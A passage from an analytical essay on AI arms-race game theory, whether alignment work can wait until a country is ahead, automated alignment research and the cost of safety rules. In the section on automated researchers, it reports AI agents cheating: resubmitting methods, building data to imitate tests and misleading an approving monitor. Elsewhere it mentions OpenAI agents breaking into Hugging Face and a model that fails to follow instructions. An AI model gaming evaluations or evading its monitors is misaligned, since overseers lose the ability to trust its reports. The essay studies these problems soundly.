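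The inequality leaves out war, although a rival that expects to be dominated has reason to attack the project first. Katzke and Futerman think the attack might be limited to computer networks, data centres or chip factories, in the hope that the victim would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They see only three ways for a racing country to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing for it. The country might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expect to win, but then the race would be close and the country couldn't count on winning.

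Racers also need victory to last. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges them to say what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If the winner does nothing to stop its rival, the rival will build AGI too and could still lose control of it. Making victory last would take the kind of conquest or threats that Arbel and Tokson describe.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Racers often say that holding back is useless because the rival will hurry anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and Dung and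 Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racers have the order wrong.

Katzke and Futerman instead call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. The difference is the payoff from racing alone, which is worth less than mutual restraint if it brings a large enough risk of war or of a runaway AI. In that case, a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race.

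Which dilemma countries face depends on how bad a loss of control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing makes a state's system completely safe but slows the state down. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*K* to both states, where *K* can be many times larger than 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0.

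In this example, two states are equally capable, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels that the paper illustrates. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 82 per cent chance. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give these expected payoffs.

| What the two states do | *K* = 1 | *K* = 5 | *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
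| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| We race and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| We pause and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When *K* is 1, we do better by racing whatever the rival does, even though both states would prefer a mutual pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a race is the only stable outcome, and the paper calls this world preemption. When *K* is 5, in the world of trust, we do better by pausing if the rival pauses and racing if it races. When *K* is 10, in the world of safe harmony, we do better by pausing even if the rival races, because a second reckless competitor would make a catastrophe still more likely. For two equal states, preemption changes to trust when *K* is about 1.6, and trust changes to safe harmony when *K* is about 8.9.

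In the remaining world, subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard takes the risk of racing. This requires one state to be clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and *K* is 2. The leader does better by pausing, even though its chance of winning would fall to 62 per cent if the laggard raced. The laggard does better by racing, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent.

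These thresholds bear on the earlier dispute about *R*. On the same scale, a rival's safe victory is a loss of 1 for us and a catastrophe is a loss of 1 + *K*. A race is therefore the only stable outcome between equals if a rival's victory is more than about 39 per cent as bad as a loss of control. If it is less than about a tenth as bad, a state should pause regardless. Alexander's near indifference in 2023 puts him in safe harmony, while anyone who thinks Chinese rule would be as bad as extinction falls well within preemption.

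This looks harsher than the delay inequality, where an *R* half the size of *C* was low enough for a delay to be worthwhile, but the difference comes from the size of the delay. A full pause in this model lowers the chance of winning by 32 points and the risk by 15, whereas the delay in the earlier example lowered each by 5. A country might therefore be right to refuse a unilateral moratorium but wrong to refuse a short delay for alignment work. Roussel and colleagues admit that they leave out the option in between, where a state keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety.

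They chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of experts. In one, with more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, which doesn't single out 15 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk, their formulas move the two thresholds for equal states to about 2.9 and 5.2, so preemption and safe harmony each cover a wider range and trust covers a narrower one. Racing also adds less speed in that case, because the model ties the speed a state gains to the safety it gives up. The paper hasn't been through peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but the paper's suggestion that governments are moving towards a high *K* rests partly on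 opinion polls and summit declarations, which are weak evidence of what a government would do in a close race.

### How a rival's progress affects safety

A pause is all or nothing, but a developer can also cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of this that most later work builds on. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, there is a 60 per cent chance that its AI works and a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

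A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if the other team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which equals *R*/*C*. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

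*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front. That level is its lead divided by enmity, *e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader divides the capability gap by enmity and chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That would be worth nearly 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win, so the follower would take that risk. If enmity were 1, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.3. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could be completely safe.

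The lead and the safety level are measured in the same units, so a lead of 1 is just long enough to take every precaution. A leader that far ahead never has to cut any of them, however much the two sides hate each other. Whether a country is in that position depends on how long its lead is and how long alignment takes, neither of which can be worked out from the model.

Knowing more about a rival can make the outcome worse. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the average gap between two teams is a third. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals the gap, so safety averages a third and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance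 of winning by *ε*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

A team that knows it is barely ahead must give up nearly all its safety, because a small cut by its rival would decide the race. If a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, a small cut has only an average chance of mattering. Information has a larger effect on risk when capability counts for more. When capability ranges from 0 to 2, the risk of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capability and about 42 per cent if they are fully informed. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a team may not know its own capability, because developers can know their resources exactly and still not know how hard AI is to build.

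Lowering enmity makes everyone safer in this model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, consider a promise by every company to give part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes, which would make losing the race less bad. Suppose enmity is 1, the lead is 0.3, and every company pledges half the prize to causes it values 60 per cent as much as keeping the money. By the paper's formula, effective enmity falls to about 0.63 and the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48. Governments could try something similar by promising to share the benefits of AI with the losing side, but the promise would have to be credible even though nobody could force the winner to keep it.

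### Firms that can respond to each other

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses once and can't react to the others, whereas real competitors watch each other for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level of safety knowledge. Once it goes beyond that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability advances, and shrink at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's advances.

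If both firms race, they advance faster than they would by keeping pace with safety, and their profits grow at a rate that is higher by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the effective risk of disaster is lower than that extra growth, each firm can secure the payoff from racing whatever the other does, and that payoff is higher than what it would get if both kept pace with safety forever. Both firms are therefore better off racing, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. If they also discount the future enough, they race forever in every equilibrium.

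When the risk is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable. This is again a trust dilemma, because the firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone against a rival that always races. In one example, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing such a rival and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while first. When the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

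Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. With *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If it advances at nine tenths of their top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up much less growth. So alignment work that speeds up safety knowledge can make restraint easier for every firm, as well as making one system safer.

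Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's newest models stay hidden until release, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if they release their models quickly enough. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that ignorance is safer. Both can be right, because in Armstrong's model a team uses information to work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win, while in Fudenberg and Koh's a firm uses it to punish a rival for cheating. Transparency is more useful over a long competition than in a final sprint. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, though they think their results might also apply to competition between America and China.

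### Three companies and a long delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), reports the largest gap between racing and coordinating. He models three companies during a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. In his model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance is 5.8 per cent.

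The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of competition to match. Only the 69 months and the 5.8 per cent are results. If he starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The common rule is drastic, allowing companies to spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on research. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 47 per cent. That is still a large improvement for a one-year delay, but it depends on the same assumptions.

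The model is more useful for explaining why companies go so fast. One more month of delay reduces the danger to all three companies, but each counts only its own third of the danger it adds. Arriving before the others also improves a company's chance of winning the market. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. If arriving early no longer helped a company to win the market, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. If each company instead counted all the danger its own research adds, but still competed for the market, the chance would fall to 33 per cent.

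More safety research helps even if nobody slows down. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The companies lose part of the improvement because they race harder when research is less dangerous. With the same safety share and a common rule, the chance is 4.1 per cent. If only one company slows to the coordinated pace, the chance falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds everyone.

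Gan models three domestic companies under a rule that can be enforced on all of them, with no foreign rival. Someone who favors racing could therefore accept all of Gan's numbers and still argue that such a rule would give China the lead. Answering that objection requires knowing how a rival state behaves when the other side holds back, which we can't learn from a model of three companies.

### Do these models justify cutting safety?

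The models all show how sensible people can end up cutting safety, but they don't show that cutting it is wise. In the example by Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 1, each of the two teams has a 50 per cent chance of winning before anyone knows who is ahead. If both committed to full safety, each would still have that chance and could expect a payoff of one half. When they race with full information, their chances of winning are unchanged, but the winner's AI works only a third of the time, so each team's expected payoff falls by two thirds, to one sixth.

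A racer could fairly reply that no country gets to choose for both sides. If the follower is willing to gamble, a leader that insists on full safety may lose to a more reckless rival. Under the model's assumptions, the leader is right to cut safety only while its enmity is high and its lead is shorter than the time its precautions would take, and it should cut no more than it must to stay ahead. In the worked example with an enmity of 0.5, cutting safety from 0.6 to 0.3 would not help the leader win more often, but would raise its chance of causing a disaster from 40 to 70 per cent.

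The companies in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's count only their own losses from a catastrophe, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about this harm. So when OpenAI or Anthropic decides how long to spend on alignment, the choice that maximises its own value may be too hasty for the United States, even if the country badly wants to beat China.

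## Could alignment wait until a country is safely ahead?

Some people who favour racing agree that alignment matters but think it should come later. They argue that a country could first build a lead over its rivals, then use that lead to slow down and work on alignment. Or researchers could wait for more capable models, which would be more useful to study and could do much of the research themselves. Both are fair reasons to put off some kinds of alignment work, but neither plan works unless the country has already done a good deal of alignment work by the time it is ahead.

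### Building a lead and spending it

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains the best-known version of the argument that a country can use a lead in AI to make time for safety work. One of its headings is "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". According to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence about a year after AGI. In his chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, he calls the problem of controlling superintelligence solvable, but warns that things could easily go wrong during such a rapid takeoff. A country with a lead could slow down at that point, while a country with a rival just behind it would have to choose between slowing down and staying in front.

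He would also use the lead to bargain. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's argument becomes a case for putting off alignment work only if a country moves people and computers away from that work to build its lead faster.

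In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls this strategy "burning a lead". He says its great advantage is that a cautious leader can do it without anyone else's agreement. But the leader gets only as much time as it is ahead by, and if everyone races for a lead to burn later, nobody may have much of one.

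Carlsmith considers how quickly rivals could catch a leader that stopped, citing an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so catching up could take anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years. A rival with half the leader's computing power would need only about eight months. These figures assume that both sides start with equally good algorithms, and progress might slow during a pause or speed up if AI did more of the research. A rival could also catch up immediately by stealing the leader's model, and the summary of *Situational Awareness* warns that this would make American safety efforts mostly irrelevant.

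To judge how much of a large lead is worth using to wait, Carlsmith compares the benefit of waiting with the dangers people face in the meantime, which a safe superintelligence might remove. He puts the average person's chance of dying at 0.75 per cent a year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at 0.1 per cent a year. On these figures, another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve that for at least a few years. The calculation leaves out rivals, so a country in a race would usually lose its lead long before waiting stopped being worthwhile.

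### When the frontier reaches the safety range

In an earlier essay, from 2025, Carlsmith describes a simple model of when a developer has to slow down. The developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI it has built or used so far, and its *safety range* extends to the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three abilities that help: safety progress, which extends the range; risk evaluation, which shows the developer where the range ends; and capability restraint, which lets the developer stop there.

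He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak flashlight for finding the slime and a heat lamp that melts it safely. They also need the patience to stand still until the slime has melted.

As a made-up example of the timing in this model, suppose a country's frontier is at level 6 and its safety range extends to level 8. The frontier rises by one level a month, and alignment work extends the range by half a level a month. After four months, both are at level 10. From then on, the country can advance safely only as fast as its range grows. A rival that started three levels behind and keeps advancing one level a month catches up in month ten.

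Suppose the country drops alignment work until its frontier reaches the edge of its safety range. The range stays at level 8, so the frontier gets there in two months. If the country then resumes alignment work at the old pace, the rival catches up in month eight. Moving researchers from alignment to capabilities might make the frontier rise a tenth faster, but the rival would then catch up only about five days later. No increase in speed would keep the country safely in front for the full ten months, because a faster frontier also reaches the edge sooner. A country that intends to stay within its safety range can't stay ahead for long unless the range keeps growing.

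The example assumes that early alignment work is as productive as later work. If early work hardly extends the range at all, dropping it costs almost nothing, which is why the argument about better models matters so much. Even so, a country that wants to put alignment off needs four things:

1. It must have a lead at the moment when its frontier reaches the edge of its safety range.
2. It must know roughly how long the lead is and where the edge is.
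3. Its government or companies must actually stop there and use the time for alignment.
4. If AI systems are to do the research, people must be able to trust them before anyone has solved alignment.

It is hard to know where the edge of the "safety range" is. A reader of Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) objects that the term could mean the most capable AI a company could handle if it did everything right, or the most capable it could handle given how companies really behave. Carlsmith replies that he had mentioned such complications and still finds the simplification useful. But the difference matters to anyone who plans to race up to the edge and stop. OpenAI misjudged what it could contain before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that relies on the first meaning may not learn where the edge is until it has crossed it.

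A single pause may not be enough either. Carlsmith expects developers to need restraint again at each new level of capability, and he thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes. A country that had used up its whole lead at one level would have none left for the next.

### Leaving the research to better models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they explain why someone might think slowing AI down does little for alignment. Researchers want to know how to align systems at least as capable as people, and it is often unclear whether lessons from weaker models will carry over. More capable models could also do alignment research. If both points are right, slowing AI would slow alignment research too.

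*The Checklist*, an essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, says that the company's safety work depends in large part on access to the most advanced technology. That is a reason to build better models, but it doesn't by itself justify neglecting alignment until they arrive. A country that keeps working on alignment will get the better models too, perhaps slightly later. To justify stopping that work, one has to show that it is nearly useless at present or that it delays the better models a lot.

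Carlsmith wants to use AI heavily in alignment research. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI improves AI, which could drive a fast takeoff. In the other, safe AI helps researchers extend the safety range, which lets them safely use more capable AI. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which models can speed up safety research enormously but can't yet overpower people, though he isn't sure that it will exist or last long. Anyone who leaves alignment to AI is relying on this sweet spot, and may need to hold development back to stay in it.

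Recent experiments make automated alignment research look practical for problems that researchers can already measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that AI agents beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten faults:

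- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, in which a model obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised
- prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violation of privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty.

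For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several tests, and the agent tried again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

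They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If training raised a model from 0.4 to 0.88, for example, it closed 80 per cent of the gap. They combined the tests so that a method got nothing if it failed to improve the score on even one test. The best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking, 82 per cent for deception and 26 per cent for sycophancy. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on a further test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

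Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score.

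Another of their experiments is more relevant to deferring alignment, because in it a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 was given an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours it found a way to close 65 per cent of the gap on the ten faults with only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72 per cent. Sonnet's result is impressive for so little data. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of capability. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether today's models could align far more capable ones.

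### What the automated researchers depended on

The agents succeeded partly because people hadn't put alignment off. People had already written the tests that measured the agents' progress and published the techniques that the agents adapted. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues took away the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29. That result is only suggestive because it comes from a single run, but the tests were indispensable. If researchers had stopped in 2023 to wait for better models, the agents of 2026 would have had fewer ideas to start from and fewer tests to measure their progress.

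The agents also have no target to work towards when a fault is new or very rare. Chen and colleagues list this as one way automated alignment could fail, since a fault that seems too minor to test for in one model could be dangerous in the next. Other faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't check whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

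The hardest problems have no reliable score. One example is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge. Bowkis and others, cited by Chen and colleagues, argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because the people checking the research may not notice its mistakes. Yet somebody would have to solve these problems before trusting a superintelligence.

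Even on measurable problems, Chen and colleagues caught some of the agents cheating, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data to imitate the tests, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the cheating produced a method that the paper reports as a success.

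That rate is low, and the safeguards seem to have worked. But the monitor that approved the methods ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as did the agents, so it might have missed the same things they did. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring. Working in teams might make things worse, since a study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. So a country that leaves alignment to AI needs good ways to check AI researchers by the time it hands over the work, and it can't rely on those researchers to invent the checks, because it doesn't yet trust them.

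### Do leaders spend their leads?

OpenAI once made a plan much like this one. In 2023 it announced that it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, because people wouldn't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It promised its Superalignment team, which included Aschenbrenner, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 Fortune report that OpenAI never kept this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team that same year.

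GPT-4 had put OpenAI ahead of its competitors in 2023, so the company was in a better position than most to set aside resources for alignment. OpenAI had promised computing power rather than time, but the temptation to use those resources to get further ahead is similar, because a chip running alignment experiments can't also train the next model. A lead makes that temptation easier to resist but doesn't remove it.

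Anthropic's rules now tie pausing development to having a lead over competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and earlier versions promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

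There is a case for this condition, because if a company stops when others are level with it, they may build the same dangerous system anyway, perhaps with less care. But a model isn't any safer because a competitor has one too, and under the new policy Anthropic is least likely to pause when the race is closest. The lead-spending argument has the same weakness, since it covers alignment only when a country is ahead, and not when the country reaches the edge of its safety range with a rival level with it.

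Companies do sometimes give up time for safety, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay in November and OpenAI did when it paused training in September. But OpenAI acted after its agents had misbehaved, so its pause is poor evidence that a company will stop before something goes wrong.

A requirement to stop would be more dependable than a promise. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It describes four kinds of argument a developer could use: that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Carlsmith would have governments require safety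 cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and make it illegal to proceed until a neutral body had approved them.

Such a rule would make it much harder to put off alignment. A developer can argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe only while the system is fairly weak. After that, it has to show that its controls work, that the system is trustworthy, or that its AI advisers are trustworthy. A developer that had put off alignment would lose the easy argument before it had evidence for any of the others.

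### Which work can wait

Researchers can reasonably put off work that depends on the details of systems nobody has built. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) argues for an early start, but concedes that nobody can predict how superintelligence will surpass human experts. Any fix specific to such a system will have to wait until it exists. Companies can also wait to fix well-understood faults in their next model, since they need the model first and automated researchers may then do much of the work in days. They also gain little by perfecting a small model they are about to replace.

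Other work has to come first because later work depends on it. Automated researchers need tests to work toward, and people need to look for faults that no test yet covers. Developers need reliable ways to catch an AI researcher that cheats, and a way to tell when they are near the edge of their safety range. They also have to align the models they already use internally, since those models will do the research and can do harm before release, as OpenAI learned in July. Bowman accepts that safety work needs advanced models but still expects most of Anthropic's work to come before AI becomes transformative.

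Anyone racing to build AGI also has a selfish reason to start alignment work early. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, a post that predates *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the inability to align AGI could be the main obstacle to using it. He doubts that anyone would let its makers deploy a system with a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, just as a regulator wouldn't approve a drug with that risk. He also asks how, even without such a danger, a company could use a model across the economy if it couldn't be sure the model would obey the law. He thought people would want a solution clear enough for a broad consensus that the system was safe, and that companies were relying too much on improvising one at the last minute.

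Aschenbrenner may overestimate how cautious governments will be. Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days suggests that some officials would accept a good deal of doubt. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it wouldn't reliably stay within its instructions, and the same could happen with a far more important model. A country that had put off alignment might then build AGI first and have to leave it unused while its rival caught up.

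## How much ground does alignment work cost in a race?

The delays that AI companies announced in 2026 for alignment and security mostly lasted weeks, while most estimates put America at least six months ahead of China. The race argument's fifth premise is that alignment work takes long enough for a rival to get there first, and a few weeks are too short for that unless the lead is much smaller than it seems. A long pause or many short delays could use up the lead.

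### What safety rules cost

In November 2025, Scott Alexander estimated how much ground alignment work loses in a race, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy and the document setting out what their models may and may not do. The companies would also have to protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government about any that could.

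Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and Alexander guesses their budgets are $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company, which would pay higher salaries. He expects GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 per cent. AI company employees told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or about 1 per cent. He allows perhaps another 1 per cent for the rules campaigners want next, outside audits and a way to check where chips are.

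Alexander thinks America has ten times as much computing power as China, and says a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If training costs 2 per cent more, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as big. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the fall from 10 to 9.8 shortens America's lead by three to six days.

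The result depends on how much training costs. For a company that spent $1 billion on a training run, $25 million would add 2.5 per cent to the cost, not counting friction. But the laws he considers apply only to the biggest companies.

Rohit Krishnan, replying in Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of these points but denies that anyone can separate the cost of testing from its effect on the rest of the company. Facebook has about 2,000 legal staff out of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, and he thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5 per cent. He expects safety rules to slow experiments in the same way, create legal uncertainty, and deter the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire.

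Krishnan is right that lost speed matters more than money. A more expensive training run sets a company back once, but a company whose research runs 5 per cent slower falls about 18 days further behind every year. But he doesn't estimate how much alignment work would slow research. The Facebook lawyers he cites do a lot that has nothing to do with safety, and he concedes that they probably prevent enough trouble to be worth having.

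Alexander's tenfold increase was meant to cover this kind of friction. By his figures, rules would have to raise the cost of training by between 10 and 21 per cent before America lost a month of its lead, which would mean the people he consulted were wrong by a factor of at least ten.

Alignment work could help or hurt a lab's hiring. A reader who knows many AI researchers told Krishnan that nearly all of them want to build AGI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He has an interest in saying so, but he would be in a position to know.

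Alexander agrees that some AI laws could do real damage. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, schools, hospitals and other institutions that use AI to make decisions must assess it every year for discrimination, notify everyone a decision might affect, and let them appeal. He fears that small organisations would give up on AI rather than comply. But the law is about discrimination, so the burden it imposes is weak evidence of how much alignment work would slow AI developers.

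### What alignment research costs

Alexander's estimate covers the tests and disclosures that a law would require, but not the researchers and chips used for alignment research, which tries to make a company's models do what the company intends.

Figures in ChinaTalk allow a rough estimate of how much lead time computing power provides. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. That should put them about 13 months ahead, before counting anything the Chinese companies gain by learning from American models. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power adds about three and a quarter months.

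Now suppose every leading American company moved a fifth of its computing power from capabilities to alignment, which is the share OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team. The advantage would fall from 16 to 12.8, and the loss in months would be

13 × log(16 ÷ 12.8) ÷ log 16 ≈ 1.

Even a very large increase in alignment research would shorten the lead by only about one month. This is because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that moves a fifth of its chips to alignment research loses much less than a fifth of its progress.

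The one-month estimate may be too high, because some alignment research also makes products better. It may also be too low, because it includes chips but not researchers, who may be harder to replace, and because it depends on the past relation between computing power and progress continuing. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a month lost at the start could grow into a much larger gap.

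Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its own models in August 2026, and Heath (2026) reports that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Heath calls this a substantial tax. But even if it applied to every chip owned by OpenAI and every other American company, the formula above gives a loss of about 26 days. The real loss is smaller, because OpenAI monitors only some of its internal use and the figure doesn't apply to training.

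### How long is the lead?

A one-month delay matters a great deal if America is four months ahead and much less if it is two years ahead. Recent estimates of the lead cover almost that whole range, partly because they measure different things.

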